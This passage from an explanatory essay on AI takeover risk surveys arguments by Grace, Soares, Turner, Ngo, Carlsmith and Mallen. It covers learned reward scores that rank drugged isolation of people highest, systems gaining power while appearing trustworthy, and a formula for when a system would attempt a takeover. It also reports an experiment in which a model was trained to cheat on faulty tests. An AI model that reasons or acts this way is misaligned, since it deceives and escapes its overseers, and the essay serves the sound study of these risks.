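| Drugged isolation | 10 | −10 |

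As long as the system can only tell jokes or help, the learned scores and the true scores both rank help first. Under the formula for reward models, the learned scores imply an 88% chance that a rater would prefer help to jokes, and the true scores imply a 95% chance. Developers who checked the system against their raters would find a slight inaccuracy and no sign of danger. Once the system can drug and isolate people, the same goal leads it to do so, and the result is 18 points worse than real help.

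An idea that was slightly wrong about everything could not cause this. Write L for the learned score and T for the true score, and suppose they never differ by more than ε for any option. If the system chooses x because it has the highest learned score, and b is the option that is truly best, then

$$T(x) \geq L(x) - \varepsilon \geq L(b) - \varepsilon \geq T(b) - 2\varepsilon$$

The system's choice can be at most 2ε worse than the best one. If every score were accurate to within 1 point, the system could lose no more than 2 points, however many options it had. In the table, the learned idea is off by 1 point for jokes and 20 for drugged isolation, so the guarantee only limits the loss to 40 points, which makes it useless.

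The direction of the error also matters, because a system that underrated drugged isolation by 20 points would not have chosen it. A search for the highest score tends to find options that the learned idea overrates, and a longer search finds more of them. Suppose one option in a million is as badly overrated as drugged isolation. A system that scores ten options at random has about a 0.001% chance of finding one of these, while a system that scores ten million is almost certain to find one and will then rank it above every option it has scored correctly.

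Approval training could easily produce errors of this kind. A system that learned to care about whether people appear to be well would judge nearly every ordinary case correctly, but go badly wrong once it controlled what people see. More comparisons of ordinary answers would not correct the error. Developers could correct it for drugged isolation by including that option in the comparisons, but they could not do this for options nobody had thought of, or whose harm the raters could not detect.

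### Whether learned concepts leave anything out

People disagreed about this long before anyone trained language models on approval. Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then rewarding more complex machines when people were happy. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence built this way would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, machines would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, so pictures of smiles would not fool them.

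Yudkowsky later argued more generally that human value is fragile, meaning that a future designed without just one part of it could be worthless. For example, a system designed to promote everything people value except variety might repeat a single perfect moment forever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this shows only that value does not survive the complete removal of one of its parts. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet networks that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace shows eight unselected computer-generated faces and says that almost none she has seen from that generator are obviously misshapen. A child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose, and someone who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a network that learns from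 large amounts of data makes much smaller mistakes. Grace suspects that writing values down seemed a more likely plan in 2009, when Yudkowsky made his argument.

Grace also asks how accurate a system's values need to be. People's values differ, probably even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within the normal human range, a future it controlled would be no worse on average than one controlled by a person. She says she cannot think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and doubts that giving satisfaction a little more weight relative to joy would ruin the future. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to share its developers' values, since its real values could be almost anything.

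Grace's point about the human range has a weakness, because people with similar values can want very different things at the extreme. A passage quoted by the research organisation AI Impacts in *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and would agree on many practical questions, such as whether to cure a painful disease. Given unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty, because nothing could suffer there. It is therefore less reassuring if an AI's values fall within the human range, though a person with that power would pose the same danger.

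### The search for the most face-like image

Soares replied to Grace's comparison that he would be impressed when the most face-like image possible looked human. He agreed that AI systems can learn what a face is. But when a system makes an image as face-like as it can, the result does not look much like a face, and he thinks the same would happen if a system pushed its idea of what people value as far as possible.

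In the discussion that followed, critics replied that Soares had misunderstood how face generators work. A generator turns random numbers into an image that resembles its training photographs, and does not search for the most face-like image possible. Researchers can produce the most typical face by setting all the random numbers to zero. One commenter did this with a well-known generator and got an ordinary face.

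The grotesque images come from a different kind of network, which scores how much an image looks like a face. If researchers repeatedly adjust an image to raise that score, they get something that no longer looks human. Soares's defenders think this is the right comparison, because a system that pursues a goal looks for options that score highly on it. They point out that someone who wants to write an excellent essay does not want the most probable essay. According to one of them, the most probable text under a language model would be a single word, or the same word repeated.

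The critics responded that a planning system could be built more like a generator, so that it considers only plans resembling those people make. This would be safer, but people have never made plans far beyond human ability, so the system would have none to imitate. To produce such plans, it would need a way to judge which unfamiliar plans were good, and it could then exploit mistakes in that judgement.

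Grace and Soares can both be right about faces. Generated faces support Grace's claim that a network can learn a complicated human concept without leaving out anything important. They do not show that the option scoring highest on a learned concept will be good, which is what Soares doubts. Hibbard's answer to Yudkowsky does not show this either, because a network may recognise expressions more accurately than any person and still give its highest score to an image that a person would not recognise as an expression.

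Because of its penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the training method that Ouyang and colleagues used falls between generating typical answers and searching for the highest score. If training fully succeeded with a penalty of strength β, the system would choose an option y with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{L(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model tells jokes about 70% of the time, gives real help about 30% of the time and chooses drugged isolation once in a million. With β at 1 and the learned scores from the table, the trained system would choose drugged isolation about 0.002% of the time and real help about 76% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would choose drugged isolation about 99.9% of the time. The learned scores are the same in both cases, so their flaws alone do not determine the result. The protection also depends on the starting model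 assigning a very low probability to harmful plans, and Cohen and his colleagues doubt that a model trained to imitate people would do so in unfamiliar situations.

### Other values that could rule out the result

The fragility argument works only if the system's concept of satisfaction badly overrates some option, the system searches widely enough to find that option, and none of the system's other values rule it out. Real systems may not search that widely.

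Suppose the system in the table also subtracts 5 points from anything done to people without their consent. Drugged isolation then scores 5, below jokes and real help. The system can make the right choice here with an imperfect understanding of consent and the same flawed idea of satisfaction as before.

A wider search might find a way around this, such as persuading people to ask for the drug. Each additional value makes such loopholes rarer if the values have unrelated flaws. If one harmful option in 1,000 escapes the system's objection to drugging people, and one in 1,000 escapes its concern for consent, only one in a million escapes both. But values learned from the same raters probably share some flaws. Raters who cannot tell that a person has been manipulated will overestimate both how satisfied the person is and how freely the person agreed.

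The companion page uses chickens to show what can happen without a competing value. Farms that cared mainly about the number of eggs kept hens in terrible conditions because this was the cheapest way to produce eggs, and breeders created meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Some people press farms to treat the birds better, but only because they care about chickens as well as cheap eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI that also cared about people could treat them well, but they think this is unlikely. They write in *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page on the site, that AI probably won't care about people even a little.

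Evidence from pretraining gives some reason to disagree. If training selects a whole character, as Marks and colleagues propose, an assistant that wants people to be satisfied would probably also acquire the character's other attitudes, including an objection to locking people up. Its values would then be closer to a considerate person's than to Mink's single desire.

Having several values does not guarantee safety either. Soares's system with mixed drives had several, and it went wrong when their balance changed. If an assistant's desire to satisfy people grew stronger as it gained new powers while its respect for consent stayed the same, the desire could eventually outweigh that respect. In the table, drugged isolation again outscores real help if the penalty for ignoring consent falls below 2 points. Developers who had only seen the system choose between jokes and real help could not tell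 whether the penalty was 5 points or 1.

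## Whether a system would push its goal to the maximum

Drugged isolation outscored real help in the three-option example, but a system would choose it only if it searched for the highest score and acted on whatever it found. Premise 3 of the disaster argument assumes that a system would do this, over long periods and by any means. But a system could want people to be satisfied without doing this, just as a host who wants guests to enjoy an evening does not usually try to keep them there forever or invite the whole city.

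### One offer and four kinds of concern

Suppose a system could control what a city's million residents read, hear and learn from one another, and nobody would ever notice. This control would raise the residents' measured satisfaction from 92 to 99 out of 100, and the system treats the measure as accurate. Whether it would take control depends on what form its satisfaction goal takes.

| Form of concern | Answer | Reason |
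|---|---|---|
| Make total satisfaction as large as possible | Accepts | The total rises by seven million points |
| Bring satisfaction to 90 and stop | Declines | The residents are already above 90 |
| Please the person at hand | Usually declines | Most residents are not talking to it |
| Follow rules about how to treat people | Refuses | Secret control breaks a rule, whatever the gain |

The system that maximises the total has an unbounded goal, because more power always lets it raise the total. After one city it would move on to the next, and it might also try to increase the number of residents. The system that stops at 90 has a satiable goal, meaning one it can fully or almost fully meet with modest resources, so more power adds little.

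A satiable goal can still cause trouble. If satisfaction fell to 80 and secret control were the easiest way to raise it, the system that stops at 90 would have a reason to accept control. It might accept even at 92 if it wanted to be as certain as possible of staying above 90. Suppose ordinary good service has a 97% chance of keeping satisfaction above 90 for a decade, and control has a 99.9% chance. Control would then make the system 2.9 percentage points more likely to meet its goal, even though it has no use for the extra seven points of satisfaction.

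A system whose goal is to please the person it is talking to could still manipulate that person, as chatbots trained on ratings did with simulated users. But it has little reason to prepare for a takeover whose benefits would come long after the conversation ends.

Approval training scores one answer at a time, usually for one user. It doesn't require a system to add up satisfaction across people or years. A system that cares about the current user and follows some rules of conduct could earn the same scores as one that wants to maximise total satisfaction. Defenders of premise 3 therefore need a further reason to expect an unbounded goal.

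### Caring about a result and searching for a top-rated plan

In late 2022 Turner argued that caring about something differs from searching for the plan that a judge would rate highest. His example is a mother whose son misbehaves at school. She could lead him to care about working hard and behaving well, or about choosing plans that she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour.

At first the two versions of the boy act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and she would unknowingly rate a plan slightly higher if it kept her son near the gym. The boy who wants high evaluations starts to work a little less and spend more time there. As he becomes far more intelligent, he finds larger flaws in her judgement. Perhaps, if he scribbled certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, she would give the plan ten million points instead of the usual eight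 or nine. He has a strong reason to look for tricks like this. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for them, and he would reject the scribbling plan if he thought of it, because it involves no work.

Turner also describes how the second boy might think on his first day. His friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he keeps listening, he will daydream through his maths class. He makes an excuse about a homework problem and walks away. He has found a plan that leads him to work more, without searching all possible plans for the one he would rate as the most hard-working.

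On this view, a system uses its values to guide its search, not as a score to maximise. Turner adds that a system able to reflect on its own thinking would avoid plans that might fool it. If it wanted diamonds, it would realise that a misleading plan produces few diamonds, so it would not look for such plans. A long search for the highest score tends to find options that score too highly because the system's idea of its goal is flawed, so a system that cares about the result has a reason not to search that way.

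This protects a system from choices it would itself consider mistakes, but not from having standards that people would reject. A system that knows drugged isolation only resembles satisfaction will avoid it, but one whose concept of satisfaction includes drugged contentment could choose the drug after considering only two or three plans. One critic of Turner's argument made the related point that a short list of plans is only as safe as the process that produces it. Turner accepts that a superintelligent system's values matter and that something else could go wrong.

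His argument also makes a desire for approval look more dangerous. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a judge of plans that holds up when a comparably intelligent system searches for its flaws. He therefore wants developers to abandon designs in which the system aims for a high evaluation. If approval training did make a system want top ratings above all else, Turner would expect it to exploit whoever gave them. His doubts about premise 3 therefore depend heavily on his rejection of premise 2.

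### How many small concerns could become one large one

A system's concerns could start narrow and widen later. Richard Ngo argues in *Value systematization* (2023) that this is the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire broad goals that favour a takeover. Value systematization is the process by which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. In this process, pressure towards simpler values competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the pressure to keep the values and goals the agent already has.

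His account of how this could happen in an AI system has roughly four steps:

1. Training gives the system many values connected with whatever earned high scores. People generally approve of some, such as honesty. They approve of others, such as forming emotional bonds with users, only in some settings. They reward a few by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving it.
2. The system behaves acceptably at first, because extreme misconduct would conflict with many of these values at once.
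3. Further training, or the system's own reasoning about hard cases, produces a simpler value that covers several old ones. Forming emotional bonds and appearing trustworthy might both become ways of gaining influence over people.
4. The system now treats good behaviour as a means to the new goal. Outwardly it may change very little until it can take more decisive action.

The third step might not happen until the system is in use and encounters situations unlike those in its training. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

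An assistant that comforts one user, corrects another's accounts and avoids lying to either might similarly conclude that all three are ways of raising satisfaction. It would then value honesty only when honesty raised satisfaction, and would have a reason to accept secret control of the city. Ngo describes a similar change in a person who values honesty for its own sake, then becomes a utilitarian and starts lying whenever it is useful.

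Human experience gives this account mixed support. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about total welfare. Many people extend their concern from those around them to a far wider circle, and some turn a childhood desire to win games into a desire for large-scale achievement. But Ngo notes that utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than about keeping their existing values, and that people rarely feel an urge to reduce their taste in food to a principle. One commenter on the essay cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that educated Westerners are especially inclined to base all of morality on harm, which suggests that the habit comes partly from culture and schooling. People's values can also narrow, as when someone who wanted to do good in general comes to care mostly about one cause.

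Another commenter asks why an agent that cares about three things would rewrite itself to care about a fourth that merely summarises them. It could use the summary as a shortcut and still check its decisions against the original three. Ngo replies that the original values often don't settle what to do when they conflict, or when it is unclear what counts as a lie, and that a broader value can. A third commenter thinks an agent could also settle such cases with exceptions, letting different rules take priority in different kinds of situation, just as expert chess players add exceptions to their rules as they improve. A large network can hold many exceptions, so the need to resolve conflicts does not guarantee that one goal will replace the rest. Ngo himself expects early advanced systems to need simplicity less than people do, because brains face tighter limits on size and data.

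A broad value also need not be something to maximise. "Never secretly control anyone" is about as simple as "raise satisfaction" and applies to just as many people, but a system could not do more of it by gaining power. Ngo considers some of the possible outcomes he lists helpful, such as benevolence towards other agents. He doubts that reflection would lead systems to settle on reward, since "high reward" has no clear meaning after training stops. He also agrees that the idea is very speculative.

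### Safety through refusal

Carlsmith accepts that a system with a slightly wrong long-term goal would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued that goal hard enough, so he wants safety to rest on systems that refuse to seize power. Whether a system refuses depends, in his account, on four quantities:

- satisfaction, which here means how happy the system itself is with its best option that leaves people in control
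- inhibition, or how averse it is to the things it would have to do to seize power
- failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt
- ambition, or how much it wants the power that success would bring.

A simplified model shows how these combine. Let S be the value the system places on cooperating, A the value of success, F the loss from failure, I the penalty it attaches to the necessary actions, and p its probability of succeeding. It attempts a takeover only if

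$$pA - (1-p)F - I > S$$

Suppose S is 60, A is 100 and F is 50. Without inhibition, the system needs a probability of success above about 73%. An inhibition of 20 raises this threshold to about 87%, and at 40 even certain success is not enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with a huge mix of complicated preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, and that one is enough to make the whole mix impossible to satisfy. In the model, this keeps A above S however well people treat the system. Carlsmith replies that a system could have fewer and less varied preferences. Even if it has an open-ended one, its inhibition and failure aversion could outweigh its ambition. They would not if takeover were very easy, with p close to 1 and so many routes that some avoided every inhibition. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume takeover would be this easy, but that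 it need not be for systems with intermediate abilities, because developers can still restrict what those systems can do.

Carlsmith wants refusals to depend on the action a system is considering and not on its distant results. An honest person checks that what they are about to do is honest enough and then decides on other grounds. They do not look for the most honest action available or try to minimise the number of lies in the world. They might refuse to tell a lie today even if refusing meant that they would tell five later. Carlsmith compares such a constraint to a filter. A system with a filter against secret control would reject an offer to run a city secretly, without calculating how much satisfaction accepting would add.

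Filters may also tolerate small errors better than goals do. Carlsmith imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. A system that searched for the most schmonest action might find something very strange, but one that only checks whether its actions are schmonest will refuse to deceive people as long as the two concepts agree in the situations it meets. People with slightly different ideas of honesty can trust one another for the same reason.

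He concedes that if a system also has a long-term goal, it will tend to look for ways to achieve it that its constraints do not rule out, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. For example, a system that refuses to lie might find a way to gain control without lying. The more options it has, the more likely developers are to leave one off their list of forbidden acts. Developers cannot solve this by avoiding long-term goals, because customers will want some systems to pursue them, for instance by making money over ten years.

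The strength of a constraint is also hard to set. In the model, an inhibition of 20 is enough when the system has an 80% chance of success but not when it has a 90% chance, so a constraint that worked in a weaker system could fail in a stronger one. Carlsmith nevertheless advises against absolute prohibitions, since a system with an overwhelming fear of breaking a rule could become too cautious to be useful. He also warns that a system's understanding of the world might change so much that its concept of lying no longer applied in the same way. He takes seriously the broader worry that very capable minds tend strongly to pursue their own ends, and that developers who wanted obedient ones would always be working against that tendency.

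### Desires that are cheap to satisfy

Developers could also make takeover less attractive by raising S, the value of cooperating. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Redwood Research, 2026), Mallen argues that this may take few resources if a system's main unintended desire is for something like reward. He compares such desires to hunger. Evolution made people care a lot about food, and almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they could not eat otherwise. But food is fairly cheap, so hunger is compatible with being a good person.

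Mallen applies this to Alex, the system in Cotra's story. Suppose Alex wants the training program to calculate an update from a reward of 1, and does not care whether anyone uses the updated model. Developers could promise to run that calculation after every task unless they caught Alex undermining their control, and to add a small bonus for good work. They would keep using the original model instead of the updated one. Mallen admits that this desire is implausibly specific, but a system that wanted its grader to assign a high score would be just as easy to satisfy.

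To find out how much to pay the system, developers would give it real choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it most prefers and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. They would adjust the payment until the system was indifferent between the two. The payment would then be worth 99% as much to the system as its preferred cheap outcome.

Let U stand for that fraction and c for the system's confidence that developers will keep their promise. If the system has no desires that are costly to satisfy, and counts failure as worth nothing, takeover appeals to it only if

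$$p > U \times c$$

This is the earlier inequality with A set to 1 and no inhibition or failure aversion. With U at 0.99 and c at 95%, the system would have to be more than about 94% confident of success. That threshold would fall to about 59% if the system trusted the developers only 60%, and to 47.5% if it trusted them 95% but they met only half of its desire.

Developers can easily give a system high scores and favourable verdicts, but they cannot satisfy everyone in the world. Satiation would therefore help most with a system whose desire for approval has a limit, and least with one that wants as much human satisfaction as possible.

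Developers would first have to find out what a system wants. Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a charitable donation and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. It chose the donation in one conversation and declined to choose in another, and both times it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. The denials may have been accurate, but Mallen suggests the model may also have thought such preferences were unwelcome.

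Hidden ambitions are a more serious obstacle. If 90% of a system's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for long-term power, then once the larger part is satisfied, the smaller part determines its decisions, although the system would still be unusually wary of getting caught. Developers may also find it hard to earn the system's trust. They can implant false beliefs in a model, as Højmark and colleagues did, and a system that knows this has reason to doubt its memories of developers keeping their promises.

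Training a system to try hard could also undermine satiation. A system that already has nearly everything it wants may give up when its program keeps failing the tests. Developers could train it to persist, but Mallen worries that it would then care much more about the small bonus and much less about losing the guaranteed reward. He thinks there might be a fundamental trade-off between safety and trying hard.

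Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes deliberately giving a system an easily satisfied desire for a high score, alongside a desire to do what its developers intend. If training then rewards cheating, the cheating should come from the desire for a high score, which developers can satisfy once the system is deployed. *Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* (2026) reports a first test with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers taught the model about an AI character with both desires and trained it on examples of how that character would reason and respond. They then used reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test, so correct programs failed, while programs that printed the expected answers earned full marks.

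When the researchers told the trained model that its full score was guaranteed, it cheated less on new problems, but only if it had first learned from the examples. Without them, it cheated as much as it had in training. Commenters point out that the model may have learned to cheat in response to the training instructions and then cheated less because the instructions had changed. They suggest comparing instructions that differ by only a few words. Until someone does, the experiment is weak evidence that a satisfied desire stops influencing a model's choices.

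Mallen does not expect satiation to work for a system vastly more powerful than humanity. Such a system might be 99.9% confident that it could take control. Developers could hardly make it require more confidence than that before acting, because the threshold can never exceed its trust in them. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, published in May 2026, he explains why the system might act even though its desire is easy to satisfy. People are unpredictable, and they might be in the middle of a chaotic struggle for power. They might also stop honouring the arrangement once they had built a more capable system. Taking control could secure the system's supply of reward for good. Like the system that wants a city's satisfaction to stay above 90, it would gain nothing from a higher level of reward, but it would gain from greater certainty.

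A system that wants reward only for a single short task has little use for a permanent supply of it, and Mallen is also somewhat sceptical that such a limited goal would directly motivate a system to take over the world. He suggests that developers could reduce the danger by assigning small tasks, such as improving one part of a training process on a modest budget, instead of asking a system to advance AI as a whole.

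Narrow desires may not stay narrow, however, because a long-term ambition in one copy of a system could spread to others through shared memory or messages. An ambitious system or a person seeking power could also win the copies' help by promising to reward them later, since rivals can satisfy a desire that takes few resources as easily as developers can.
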